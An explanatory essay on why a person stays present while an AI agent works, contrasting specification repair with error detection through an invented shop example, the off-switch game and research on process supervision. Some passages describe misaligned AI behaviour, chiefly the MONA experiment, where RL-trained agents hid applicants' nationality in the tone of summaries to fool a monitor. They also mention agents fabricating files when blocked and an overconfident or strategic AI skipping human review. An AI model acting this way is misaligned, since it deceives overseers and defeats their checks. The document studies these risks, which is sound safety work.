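# Saying what was meant and catching mistakes: two reasons to keep a person present while an AI works

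## What a person can add while an AI is working

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running code or sending messages, and using the results to decide on the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop that continues until the agent has finished or needs a person. How much a person should be present during that loop is an open question in AI safety. One common view, the short-task safety argument, is that an AI is easier to keep safe when a human sets it small, bounded tasks than when it pursues a goal for days. Many versions of this argument depend on a person being present while the AI works.

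The principal is the person for whom the AI does the task and whose wishes define success. A principal who is present can answer questions, watch, and step in while the AI works. A stretch of work during which nobody can do any of these things is called an unattended run. Presence can help for two reasons. The principal knows what the instruction meant, and may also see that the AI has gone wrong. People who argue for short tasks often rely on one of these reasons without saying which.

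### Archiving the inactive customers

In an invented example, a shop owner tells an AI agent with access to her database to "archive the inactive customers", meaning those who have bought nothing for a year. The agent may think she means customers who have not logged in to the website for a year. This is a misreading, where the AI pursues something other than what the principal meant, though it may do so flawlessly. Or the agent may correctly look at purchases but write the date comparison the wrong way round, so that it selects the customers who bought recently. This is an execution error, where the AI has the right aim but carries it out wrongly.

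Four customers are enough to see what each failure does.

| Customer | Last login | Last purchase | What the owner wants | Misreading | Reversed comparison | Both failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | last week | three years ago | archive | keep | keep | archive |
| Ben | two years ago | last week, by phone | keep | archive | archive | keep |
| Carla | last week | last week | keep | keep | archive | archive |
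| Dov | two years ago | three years ago | archive | archive | keep | keep |

Suppose the owner opens the archive and finds Ben, who phones in an order every week, while Ada is still on the active list. The agent could have produced this result by misreading "inactive" or by reversing the comparison. To tell which, the owner would have to look up Carla or Dov, for whom the two meanings of "inactive" agree and only the reversed comparison gives a wrong answer, but she has no particular reason to check them. The last column is worse because the agent makes both mistakes. They cancel out for Ada and Ben, so an owner who spot-checks those two will conclude that the archive is correct.

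The form a breakdown takes does not show what kind of help the agent needed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of programmers working with coding agents and classified the form of each breakdown separately from its cause.

### Two kinds of information

Specification repair means supplying or correcting information about what the principal wants, after an incomplete or wrong instruction. Error detection means noticing that something the AI did, believed or reported is wrong, judged by what the principal wanted. The two give the AI different kinds of information. When the owner says "Inactive means no purchase in twelve months", she is telling the AI what she wants. This was true before the AI started, and she could say it without looking at the screen. "Ben is in the archive and he bought last week" is information about the AI's work, which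 nobody can supply without seeing the work or some report of it.

The second definition also covers the agent's beliefs, which is less obvious. Suppose the agent assumes that the orders table holds every sale, but phone orders are in a separate spreadsheet. An owner who points this out is correcting the agent's belief about the shop. This is error detection, even though no customer has moved yet, because she has not changed her wishes or explained them any better.

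The two kinds of information also differ in who can provide them. Anthropic observes that when a plan runs out, an agent can fill many of the gaps by its own research, but others are questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle". Whether "inactive" refers to logins or purchases is such a question. But anyone who has the right definition and looks can find a reversed comparison, including a colleague of the owner or a second program.

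A person can point out a mistake and clarify what they meant in the same remark. If an agent has been judging customers by their logins and the owner says, "Not Ben, he buys every week," the owner is pointing out an error and also hinting that they meant purchases. Saying only "that's wrong" would point out the error without the hint.

### Who starts the exchange

The AI can stop to ask the principal a clarifying question, or the principal can interrupt the AI while it is working. The principal can give either kind of information in either situation, which makes four cases.

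In the simplest case, the agent stops to ask whether "inactive" means no login or no purchase, and the owner's answer repairs the specification.

She can also correct the instruction without being prompted. Ten minutes in, she remembers the customers with unpaid invoices, stops the agent and tells it to leave them alone whatever their dates. Her interruption repairs the specification, since the agent had been correctly following the instruction it had.

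Now suppose the agent pauses before the final step, reports that its filter has selected 9,400 of the shop's 10,000 customers, and asks whether that looks right. The owner knows she has steady trade and says it can't be. The agent started this exchange with a question, but the owner responded by catching a mistake.

And the owner may be watching the names go by, see Ben's, and press stop, which is error detection by interruption.

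Something like both kinds of help occurs in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons for stops in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude stopped itself to clarify vague requests and to get confirmation before acting. People interrupted it to change requirements midway, or to provide "missing technical context or corrections", a category broad enough to include both kinds of help. Other stops involved neither kind, such as when the agent lacked a password or the user lost patience because it was slow.

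Who starts a repair matters because whoever starts it must first notice a problem. An agent that asks what "inactive" means has noticed that the word is ambiguous, but one that is sure it means logins will not ask. The owner then has to start the repair, and may not know that anything needs repairing.

### Knowing and being able to stop

Being able to stop an AI is different from telling it what was meant or catching its mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. The person needs self-control, to keep their mind on the job, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to avert the harm. They also need causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot that might take a stop button, while for software that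 assesses university applications it may be enough that someone can disregard its recommendation. The fourth condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it.

Information and the power to intervene are each useless without the other. As Sterz and colleagues point out, a mere observer can only watch the harm unfold, and a person with a broken stop button is no better off. Likewise, a perfect undo function doesn't help a database owner who never learns that Ben is gone. Epistemic access in their sense covers both kinds of information, since it includes understanding what the system is doing and which outcomes are most desirable.

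A person can also lose the ability to undo a mistake before finding out about it. The owner can restore an archived customer with a click, but if the agent has already written to everyone in the archive to say that their account is closed, the owner cannot unsend those letters.

People most easily confuse power with information when an AI asks for permission. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence describe a case similar to the shop example. An agent managing storage on a server deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents that the user had meant to review first. They conclude that the agent should get explicit permission before doing anything irreversible. Asking the user would have given her the power to stop the deletion. She might then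 have spotted the project documents on the list, or explained that she wanted to go through the old files herself. If she had approved the list without reading it, she would have had that power but neither caught the mistake nor said what she meant.

### Validation, verification and some other splits

Engineers have long distinguished between verifying a product and validating it. According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, which answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" Validation shows that the product serves its intended purpose and meets the customer's expectations, which answers the question "Was the right end product realized?"

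An agent that archives everyone without a recent login has correctly built something the owner didn't want, and it would pass any test written from its own reading of the instruction. A reversed comparison in the code fails verification when a tester checks it against the owner's definition.

The distinction between verification and validation is much less useful for sorting the two kinds of help. A person who validates is looking for errors in something that exists, judged by what the customer wanted, while a person who repairs a specification changes the standard used for checking. The owner who says "purchases, not logins" is changing the standard without testing anything. NASA also allows one test to serve both purposes where that saves money, and an owner who reads through twenty archived names is running such a test. She may find a mistake in the work or a flaw in her instructions without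 knowing which it is. The handbook's rule for discrepancies fits her position, since it has testers stop and then work out whether the product or the testing procedure was at fault.

Among writers on AI agents, Bansal and colleagues come closest to separating saying what was meant from catching mistakes. They describe twelve challenges in communication between people and agents, grouped largely by who has to convey information to whom. The user has to convey what the agent should achieve, and the agent has to convey what it is doing and whether it has reached the goal. Helping the user verify the agent's behaviour is a general challenge that applies in both directions. In one of their examples, the agent's only error is to misread the request. It plans a business trip as if it were a holiday, with scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. Their example for verification could involve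 a misreading or a mistake in doing the work. An agent that fixes a bug in a software project may not have understood that the fix must work with older versions, or it may understand this and fail to update the tests. A user who can inspect the work might find either problem.

Verification in their sense even includes checking whether the agent has understood the user's goals, so the direction in which information moves does not neatly match the kind of help. The direction does show when a person's help depends on seeing the agent's work. The owner can say what "inactive" means without seeing that work, but to catch the reversed comparison, she needs information from the agent before she can send a correction back.

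Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of alignment: agreeing on what to do (specification), agreeing on how to do it (process), and enabling the user to verify and understand the result (evaluation). Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, keep these three and add two for the ways agents and users adapt to each other over time. Their running example is a flight booking. The agent proposes a flight from New York's LaGuardia airport for under $400, and the user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, which is specification repair. For the end of the task, they recommend a report that compares the flight with what the user asked for, noting, for instance, that it lands thirty minutes after the deadline. A message saying only "Your flight is confirmed" would not help the user detect an error.

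The middle category doesn't fit neatly into a two-way split. Long and Chilton imagine an agent that finds the company's payment account expired, books the flight on the user's personal card instead, and reports only that the booking is complete. The agent booked the right flight and executed its commands correctly. But what a principal wants can include how the task gets done, and permission to book a flight did not include permission to choose who pays. The agent therefore misread how far the instruction went, and telling it "don't use my card" is specification repair. That repair will probably require some error detection first, when the user reads the card statement.

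Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also separates what to do from how to do it, but it counts decisions. In the Claude Code sessions it covers, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what counts as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which code to write. A reversed comparison would be an execution decision, the kind people mostly left to the AI. These percentages don't measure whether people checked the AI's decisions afterwards.

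Older research on human error offers a partial parallel. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines a slip as a case in which the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* contrasts slips with mistakes, which depart from an appropriate route to the goal. An AI that has the owner's aim right can still make either, and both would then be execution errors. Misreading the aim has no obvious place in this scheme, which starts from the intention of the person who acts, because in delegated work one party acts on another's intention.

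### What each kind of help is worth

Suppose the agent misreads the instruction with probability 0.3 and independently makes an execution error with probability 0.2. These numbers, like the shop, are invented. When the owner is present, she repairs 60% of the misreadings, which leaves a 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 probability of an unrepaired misreading. She also catches 40% of the execution errors and gets them fixed, which leaves a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 probability of an unfixed error. The task succeeds if neither failure remains.

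- With nobody present, success has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- With specification repair only, it is 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.70.
- With error detection only, it is 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.62.
- With both, it is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77.

Repair adds more than detection in this shop (0.14 against 0.06) because misreadings are more common and the owner is better at dealing with them. Different inputs could reverse the order. Together, the two add slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (0.214 against 0.200 before rounding) because some tasks have both failures, and neither kind of help can fix those alone.

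Independence is a strong assumption, because a database with badly named columns could easily lead the agent into both failures. Let *q* be the probability that both occur in the same task. Under independence *q* is 0.06, but with the same overall failure rates it could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If the owner's chance of dealing with each failure stays the same, the probability of success is 0.5 + *q* with nobody present, 0.68 + 0.4*q* with repair only, 0.58 + 0.6*q* with detection only, and 0.76 + 0.24*q* with both.

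| Help available | Failures never coincide (*q* = 0) | Independent (*q* = 0.06) | Every execution error is in a misread task (*q* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Repair only | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Detection only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

In the last column, error detection on its own adds nothing. The owner catches the reversed comparison and the agent fixes it, but the agent still archives people by login date, which isn't what the owner meant. When repair is already available, adding detection is again worth about five points. Measuring the value of checking only where nobody could explain the instruction would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that checking is worthless in the shop.

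The calculation also separates the two kinds of help more sharply than a real owner would. It credits detection only with catching execution errors, but seeing Ben's name in the archive may equally show the owner that the AI misread her request. If she then explains what she meant, both kinds of help were needed to rescue the task. If she can only tell the AI to stop, the task fails, though Ben may keep his account. The calculation measures only whether the task succeeds, not whether harm is avoided.

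### The removal test

One can test which kind of help a short-task safety argument depends on by removing one kind and checking how much of the argument still holds. The tasks have to stay equally short, because otherwise the effect of changing the person's role can't be separated from the effect of changing the size of the job. The person's power to stop or undo the work should stay fixed too.

One argument that it is safe to give an agent one small job at a time is that the owner sees each result before she sets the next job. This argument depends on her catching mistakes. If she answered every question about what she wants but never looked at a result, a reversed comparison would go unnoticed and the next job would start from a wrong archive.

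In the reverse case, she has error detection but not specification repair, so she can inspect and reject each result but cannot explain what she meant. The agent has two meanings of "inactive" and two directions for the comparison, which makes four possible filters, and each rejection rules out one. If she judges each result correctly and can undo it, the agent reaches the right filter by the fourth attempt at the latest. Real instructions have far more than two readings, so this would often be hopelessly slow, but she would still catch a wrong archive and undo it. The claim about small jobs therefore depends on error detection, while losing specification repair mostly makes the work slower.

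With neither kind of help, any remaining benefit comes from the task being short. That benefit might be substantial. If a smaller job reduced the probability of each failure to 0.1, the agent would succeed 81% of the time with nobody present, compared with 77% for the original job with both kinds of help. Making this case requires evidence that smaller jobs have lower failure rates, and a comparison of equal amounts of work. If ten such jobs make up one large job and all of them have to succeed, the chance of that is 0.81 to the tenth power, or about 12%.

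## The case that the person is needed to say what was meant

Only the shop owner can decide what she means by an inactive customer. Her instruction didn't define the term, and a longer one would have left something else undefined. If the job is short, she is still at her desk when the question comes up, and the agent can ask her. On this view, the person who gave the instructions should stay with the AI mainly to fill gaps in them, and short tasks are safer because that person is still available to answer.

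### Why instructions have gaps

Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same problem in contracts between people. An ideal contract would state what each side owes in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why nobody writes one. People cannot foresee every situation, and working out terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and thought. Some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously, or hard for a court to verify. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

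The goals that developers give to AI systems have the same gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it scored. The system learned to collect points by circling a group of targets, and never finished the race.

People sometimes leave a gap on purpose. Two firms that expect to know more in six months may write a rough contract now and plan to renegotiate it. A series of short tasks lets the shop owner do much the same. She can say "inactive" today without thinking about people who opened an account and never bought anything, and decide about them when the agent finds some. This only works if she is available then, so it is a reason to keep her present, not just to ask her for a longer instruction.

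However, the AI doesn't need to ask about everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and so ignores a vase in its path. A person working on the same terms would walk around the vase, because they know other people would condemn breaking it, even though vases aren't in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can also fill gaps from shared norms. Norms don't always give one answer, since breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. And norms can't settle whether "inactive" refers to logins or purchases in one shop. The claim that only the principal knows what was meant is therefore too strong for vases, but about right for the owner's own categories and priorities.

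### Instructions given along the way

In law, an agent is a person, such as a broker, who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, the agent acts "subject to the principal's control". Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an official comment that this control requires the principal to be able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the agent's authority throughout the relationship. These abilities correspond closely to error detection, specification repair and the power to stop, so agency law supports keeping all three, not just specification repair.

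*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that a principal can give further instructions after the work has begun, and that the agent must interpret them according to what the principal would wish at the time the agent decides how to act. If the owner decides at noon to spare customers with unpaid invoices, her noon wishes count, and she could not have included them in her nine o'clock instruction, however carefully she wrote it. This strengthens the case for keeping the principal present, because it applies even when the original instruction was clear.

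American courts treat the principal's control as part of what makes someone an agent. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), which DeMott discusses, the Supreme Court ruled that the sponsors of a California ballot initiative were not agents of the state's people when they defended it in court. One reason was that nobody had the right to direct their arguments, either at the start or along the way; the Court wrote that they "answer to no one". Unlike the sponsors, an AI in an unattended run has had instructions at the start, but nobody can add to them while it works.

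Agency law also covers cases where the principal is too busy to answer questions. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had the authority to do this, since the test is what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. That may protect the assistant, but a boss who would have preferred UPS has still spent an extra $50, and could have avoided this by adding a sentence to the instructions.

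Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that a human agent sometimes has a duty to seek clarification, but that asking burdens the principal and can undermine the value of delegating. These points apply to AI only by analogy, because the Restatement, at least for now, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

### Four reasons for limited tasks

Writers on AI safety have made a similar case without relying on law. In *Task-directed AGI*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares two designs for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of limited orders from people, while a "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why the task-directed design might be easier to make safe, but only one of them depends on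 a person being available during the task.

Yudkowsky's reason is that the AGI can query its user before and during the task. Clarifying questions can repair the specification, but only if the AGI recognises an ambiguous situation as ambiguous, as Yudkowsky himself says. If it doesn't, the user could be present throughout and never be asked. Questions asked beforehand don't require the user to stay either, since the user could answer them and then leave.

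Yudkowsky also argues that a task-directed AGI can have limited powers. A limited task requires only limited ability, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Somebody has to choose and enforce the limit, but once it is in place, it works without a person present to say what was meant or catch mistakes.

The same is true of limited scope. The AGI can finish a task within a bounded region of space and time, using bounded effort, provided that it doesn't keep rating the result higher as it spends more effort. An agent that misread "inactive" would still archive the wrong customers, but it would then stop.

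The remaining reason is that a task may be easier to describe than everything that people value, though explaining to an AGI what it means to cure cancer without killing patients is still hard. This reason concerns what the principal wants, but it reduces the need for specification repair, because a simpler description leaves less to correct later. Somebody still has to get the description right, but they may be able to do so before the work starts.

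In the discussion below the article, Yudkowsky outlines a fuller arrangement in which the AGI describes its plans and their probable consequences for people to check, then carries the plans out, and people look at the results before they ask for anything else. These checks before and after the work add error detection, which the four reasons do not mention. A critic in the same discussion suggests that the AI could predict most of the person's answers instead of asking. Yudkowsky also warns that keeping people in charge of each order may tempt them to misuse their power over the AI.

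### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical argument for consulting a person. Its model has a robot, a human with an off switch, and one action the robot could take. The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U* for certain.

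The robot moves first, and has three options.

- It can act at once and bypass the human, who then gets *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore gives the larger of *U* and 0 in every case. Its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability. Without the human, the robot has to make one choice to cover all these possibilities, and the best it can achieve is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. The gain from deferring to the human is the difference:

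E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative, because the larger of *U* and 0 is at least as large as either one. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the agent in the shop has its list of customers to archive. Archiving them has a 0.8 probability of being right, which would be worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.2 probability of being wrong, which would be worth −20. The expected value of acting alone is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is better than doing nothing, so an agent with nobody to consult would go ahead. If it shows the owner its plan and waits, she approves the plan if it is right and stops it if it is wrong, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Deferring gains 4, which is the expected loss she prevents.

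In this game the owner can only allow or stop. If she could also explain what was wrong, and the agent then produced the right archive with no further loss, every case would be worth 10. Explaining would add 2 to the 4 she already gains by stopping the bad archive. The game is therefore mainly about preventing harm and leaves out the part of specification repair that gets the task done.

### Wishes or facts

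The formula does not depend on why the person is better informed about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize their result in terms of wishes, saying that a robot has reason to defer because it is uncertain about the person's preferences and the person is good at acting on them. People usually read the game this way too. But the 0.2 could be the probability that the owner meant purchases when the agent is using logins, or equally the probability that phone orders are missing from the orders table, which the owner would know and the agent would not. In both cases, deferring is worth 8 and acting alone is worth 4.

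A footnote in the paper allows for the second case. A robot that knew exactly what the human valued might still lack some key fact, and so choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous. Stopping the robot would then correct its belief about the world, which is error detection.

To compare the value of each kind of knowledge, suppose the 0.2 risk consists of a 0.1 chance that the AI misread the owner and a 0.1 chance that phone orders are missing, and that the two never occur together. An owner who would recognise either problem still makes deferring worth 8. If she knows what she meant but not where the shop records its phone orders, she stops only the misreading, and deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 6. A bookkeeper who knows the records but not what the owner meant would also make it worth 6. If the whole 0.2 came from misreading, the bookkeeper's approval would add nothing.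 The game therefore supports specification repair over error detection only if the AI is more likely to be wrong about the person's wishes than about the facts, or if mistakes about wishes do more damage.

The game also provides little evidence about short tasks, since it has one decision and no duration. One result is relevant to the size of the task, though it comes from a simulation of a very simple model. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot more actions to choose from, making it willing to wait reduced its usefulness more sharply. They suggest that oversight will be harder to encourage as an AI's decisions become more complex, which would favour simpler tasks.

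### When the AI is sure

The main objection to relying on questions is that a confident AI does not ask them. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting for the human, and it does worse by waiting if there is any chance that the human will make the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also notes that a robot has less incentive to accept being switched off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

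An adult shop owner is more reliable than a toddler, but even occasional mistakes are enough to cause trouble. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whether the archive is good or bad. (The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake.) Deferring to her is now worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 7.4, compared with 4 for acting alone. An agent that correctly puts its chance of being right at 0.8 will therefore show her the plan. But if it wrongly puts that chance at 0.99, it will calculate that acting alone is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it will go ahead without her. Its overconfidence leaves her 3.4 worse off on average, even though its only goal is to do what she wants.

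Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Experiments are needed to show how well current agents recognise when to ask, and the number of questions they ask is not a safe guide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that it shares the human's goals, but they warn that a strategic AI could ask about the choices on which it already agrees with the human and go ahead without asking on the others.

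Defenders of this view can reply that the principal doesn't have to wait for a question. She can interrupt with a correction, just as a principal in agency law can give interim instructions. This is a good reply when she has simply remembered something, such as the customers with unpaid invoices. It is weaker when the AI has misread her, because she may not suspect this until she sees something like Ben's name in the archive. In that case she has to detect the error before she can correct the specification.

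Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an economic distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to impose one's choice, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. An owner who may interrupt an AI but cannot see its work has only formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, keeping the principal informed also has a drawback, because an agent who expects a well-informed principal to step in has less incentive to learn about the situation. Their result is about agents with interests of their own, so it may not carry over to an AI whose only goal is to help.

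The owner can get around the AI's overconfidence by requiring it to state how it understood her instruction before it acts, however sure it is. For example, it could say, "I will archive everyone who has not logged in for a year." The waiting option in the off-switch game works this way, because the robot announces what it is about to do and doesn't have to know which part is doubtful. The owner still has to notice that the sentence is wrong, so this too is error detection. But comparing one sentence with what she meant is much easier than searching an archive of thousands of customers for someone like Ben.

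### Taking away each kind of help

The removal test shows how much this view depends on error detection. If the owner can inspect the work but cannot say what she meant, the view's central claim fails because the agent has nobody to ask. The owner can still prevent harm, as the human does in the off-switch game, but otherwise she must rely on slow trial and error.

Now suppose she can answer every question and add instructions, but cannot see the work or any report of it. If the agent reliably recognises when an instruction is ambiguous, it will avoid misreadings as well as before. If it is confident in a misreading, it will archive the wrong people unless she happens to mention purchases. On this view, specification repair is therefore always needed, and error detection is needed too when the AI cannot recognise its own misreadings.

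The case that the person is needed to say what was meant depends less on keeping tasks short. The agent mainly needs to be able to reach its owner, who can correct the specification at any point in a week-long task if she answers her phone. Short tasks make this easier, since few people can stay available for days. They also help with an agent that never asks questions, because it has to come back for its next instruction. She can then word that instruction more carefully, but she would have to look at what the agent did with the last one to know that she should.

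## The case that the person is needed to catch mistakes

Suppose the shop owner's instruction leaves nothing out. The agent must archive everyone who has bought nothing for twelve months, online or by phone, except customers with unpaid invoices. The agent can still write the date comparison the wrong way round. It can also fail and hide the failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents that ran into obstacles made up files or used other sources in place of ones they couldn't reach. A clarifying question would not help, because the instruction was already complete. Somebody has to look at the work, and on this view short tasks are safer because a person can check them properly.

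Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, researchers at Google DeepMind, explain in a 2025 post why single actions should be easier to judge than long plans. An AI that takes many steps can use the early ones to tamper with whatever the checker relies on, or to reach situations that no person has seen. A single action gives it fewer chances to do either, and usually does less damage.

The argument depends heavily on small pieces being easier to check. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of going wrong. With no checks, the whole job is right about 60% of the time. If the owner checks only the finished job, and spots and fixes 40% of the bad ones, that rises to 76%. If she checks every step and catches and fixes 80% of the bad ones, it rises to 90%. But if she catches only 40% of the bad steps, the figure is 74%, slightly lower than if she had checked only the finished job.

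### Judging the reasoning

Developers often train an AI on results, adjusting it until its final answers score well. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun describe an alternative called process supervision. The designer splits a long task into short steps that each make sense on their own, and trains the AI on whether the reasoning in each step is good.

One example is deciding whether to take iron supplements. The AI would clarify what benefit the person hopes for, search for studies, and check whether each one was a randomised trial, had subjects who resembled the person, and had a low risk of bias. Then it would discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or grade any of these steps without waiting to see whether the iron helps. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before it was deployed because they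 understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for working like this. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over thirty years, results arrive too late to train on. And an AI trained on results may eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. They also see a threat to their own method. Developers can nearly always improve a score by training the whole chain of steps together on the final result, but the separate steps then soon become meaningless to a reader.

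### Rewarding one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total. In a task with two steps, training credits the first action with *r*₁ + *r*₂, its own reward plus the next one. Training can therefore reinforce an early action because it sets up a later one that earns a high reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

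MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It credits each action only with

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards.

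In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated loan applications in which the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. An agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A second copy of the model monitored the rewriting and penalised any mention of nationality, even an implicit one. The researchers trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, using the same rewards.

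The ordinary agents scored almost perfectly and rarely incurred a penalty. They had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply. The MONA agents scored about 70%, and the swap did not change their scores.

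Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and the monitor notices nothing. An honest summary earns 0 itself and leads to a decision that earns 0.7 on average, while a coded summary earns 0 and leads to a decision that earns 1. Ordinary training counts both rewards, so it favours the code. MONA credits the summary only with its own reward, which is 0 in both cases, so training gives the agent no reason to learn the code. When approval instead depended on how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the loan, the coding came back.

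This is good evidence about what training rewards, but poor evidence about human overseers, because a language model did the monitoring. The researchers also designed the two-step task to make cheating easy to see. MONA does not prevent a single bad step that earns a high reward. In a programming experiment, for example, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately, which applies the short-task safety argument to training.

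### A person who acts on each output

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested keeping the person involved after training. He thought the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps. As LessWrong's *Tool AI* summarises it, Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the user instead of driving. A driver who sees that the route crosses a closed bridge can take another one. In the shop, a tool would list names on the screen and leave the archiving to the owner.

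A commenter below Karnofsky's post pointed out that this works for driving directions but may not work for large, complicated plans, because people who follow a plan without understanding it could carry out a harmful scheme themselves. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that designing a safe tool is not much easier than designing a safe agent, though he did not deny some difference in safety.

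Another commenter, a system administrator, described how tools turn into agents at work. The administrator would write a program to answer a question, then let it act with as little human input as possible once its answers were reliable. This is a sensible way to save time, but it removes the person at the point when they have stopped expecting errors.

### Present in training or present in use

Process supervision and MONA need somebody to judge steps while developers are training the AI, whereas tool AI needs somebody while the AI is doing the job. If the owner goes home and lets the software archive customers overnight, she loses the protection of tool AI, because nobody is choosing what to do with each output. The agent still has whatever it learned from overseers in training.

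Karnofsky later supported a version of process supervision, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) explains how it would work. The AI thinks without access to the outside world, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. An auditor judges a small fraction of these proposals before they are carried out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to them. A simple program can carry out the rest immediately. An agent trained this way could take ten thousand short steps overnight with nobody watching.

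The overseer during training is also rarely the person the AI will work for. They can teach an agent to test its date comparisons, but they have never seen this shop, so they can't notice that tonight's comparison is reversed or that the phone orders are in a separate spreadsheet. MONA and process supervision are therefore reasons to train an AI on short steps, but they don't show whether the owner needs to stay at her desk.

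### Watching the work as well as the result

Even a person who is present during use may look too late. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output. An agent may delete files, leak private data or spend money on the way to a result, and developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance. Someone therefore has to assess its actions as it takes them. In the shop, the agent might upload the customer list to a public website that tidies up dates, and then archive exactly the right people. An owner who checked only the archive would miss the leak.

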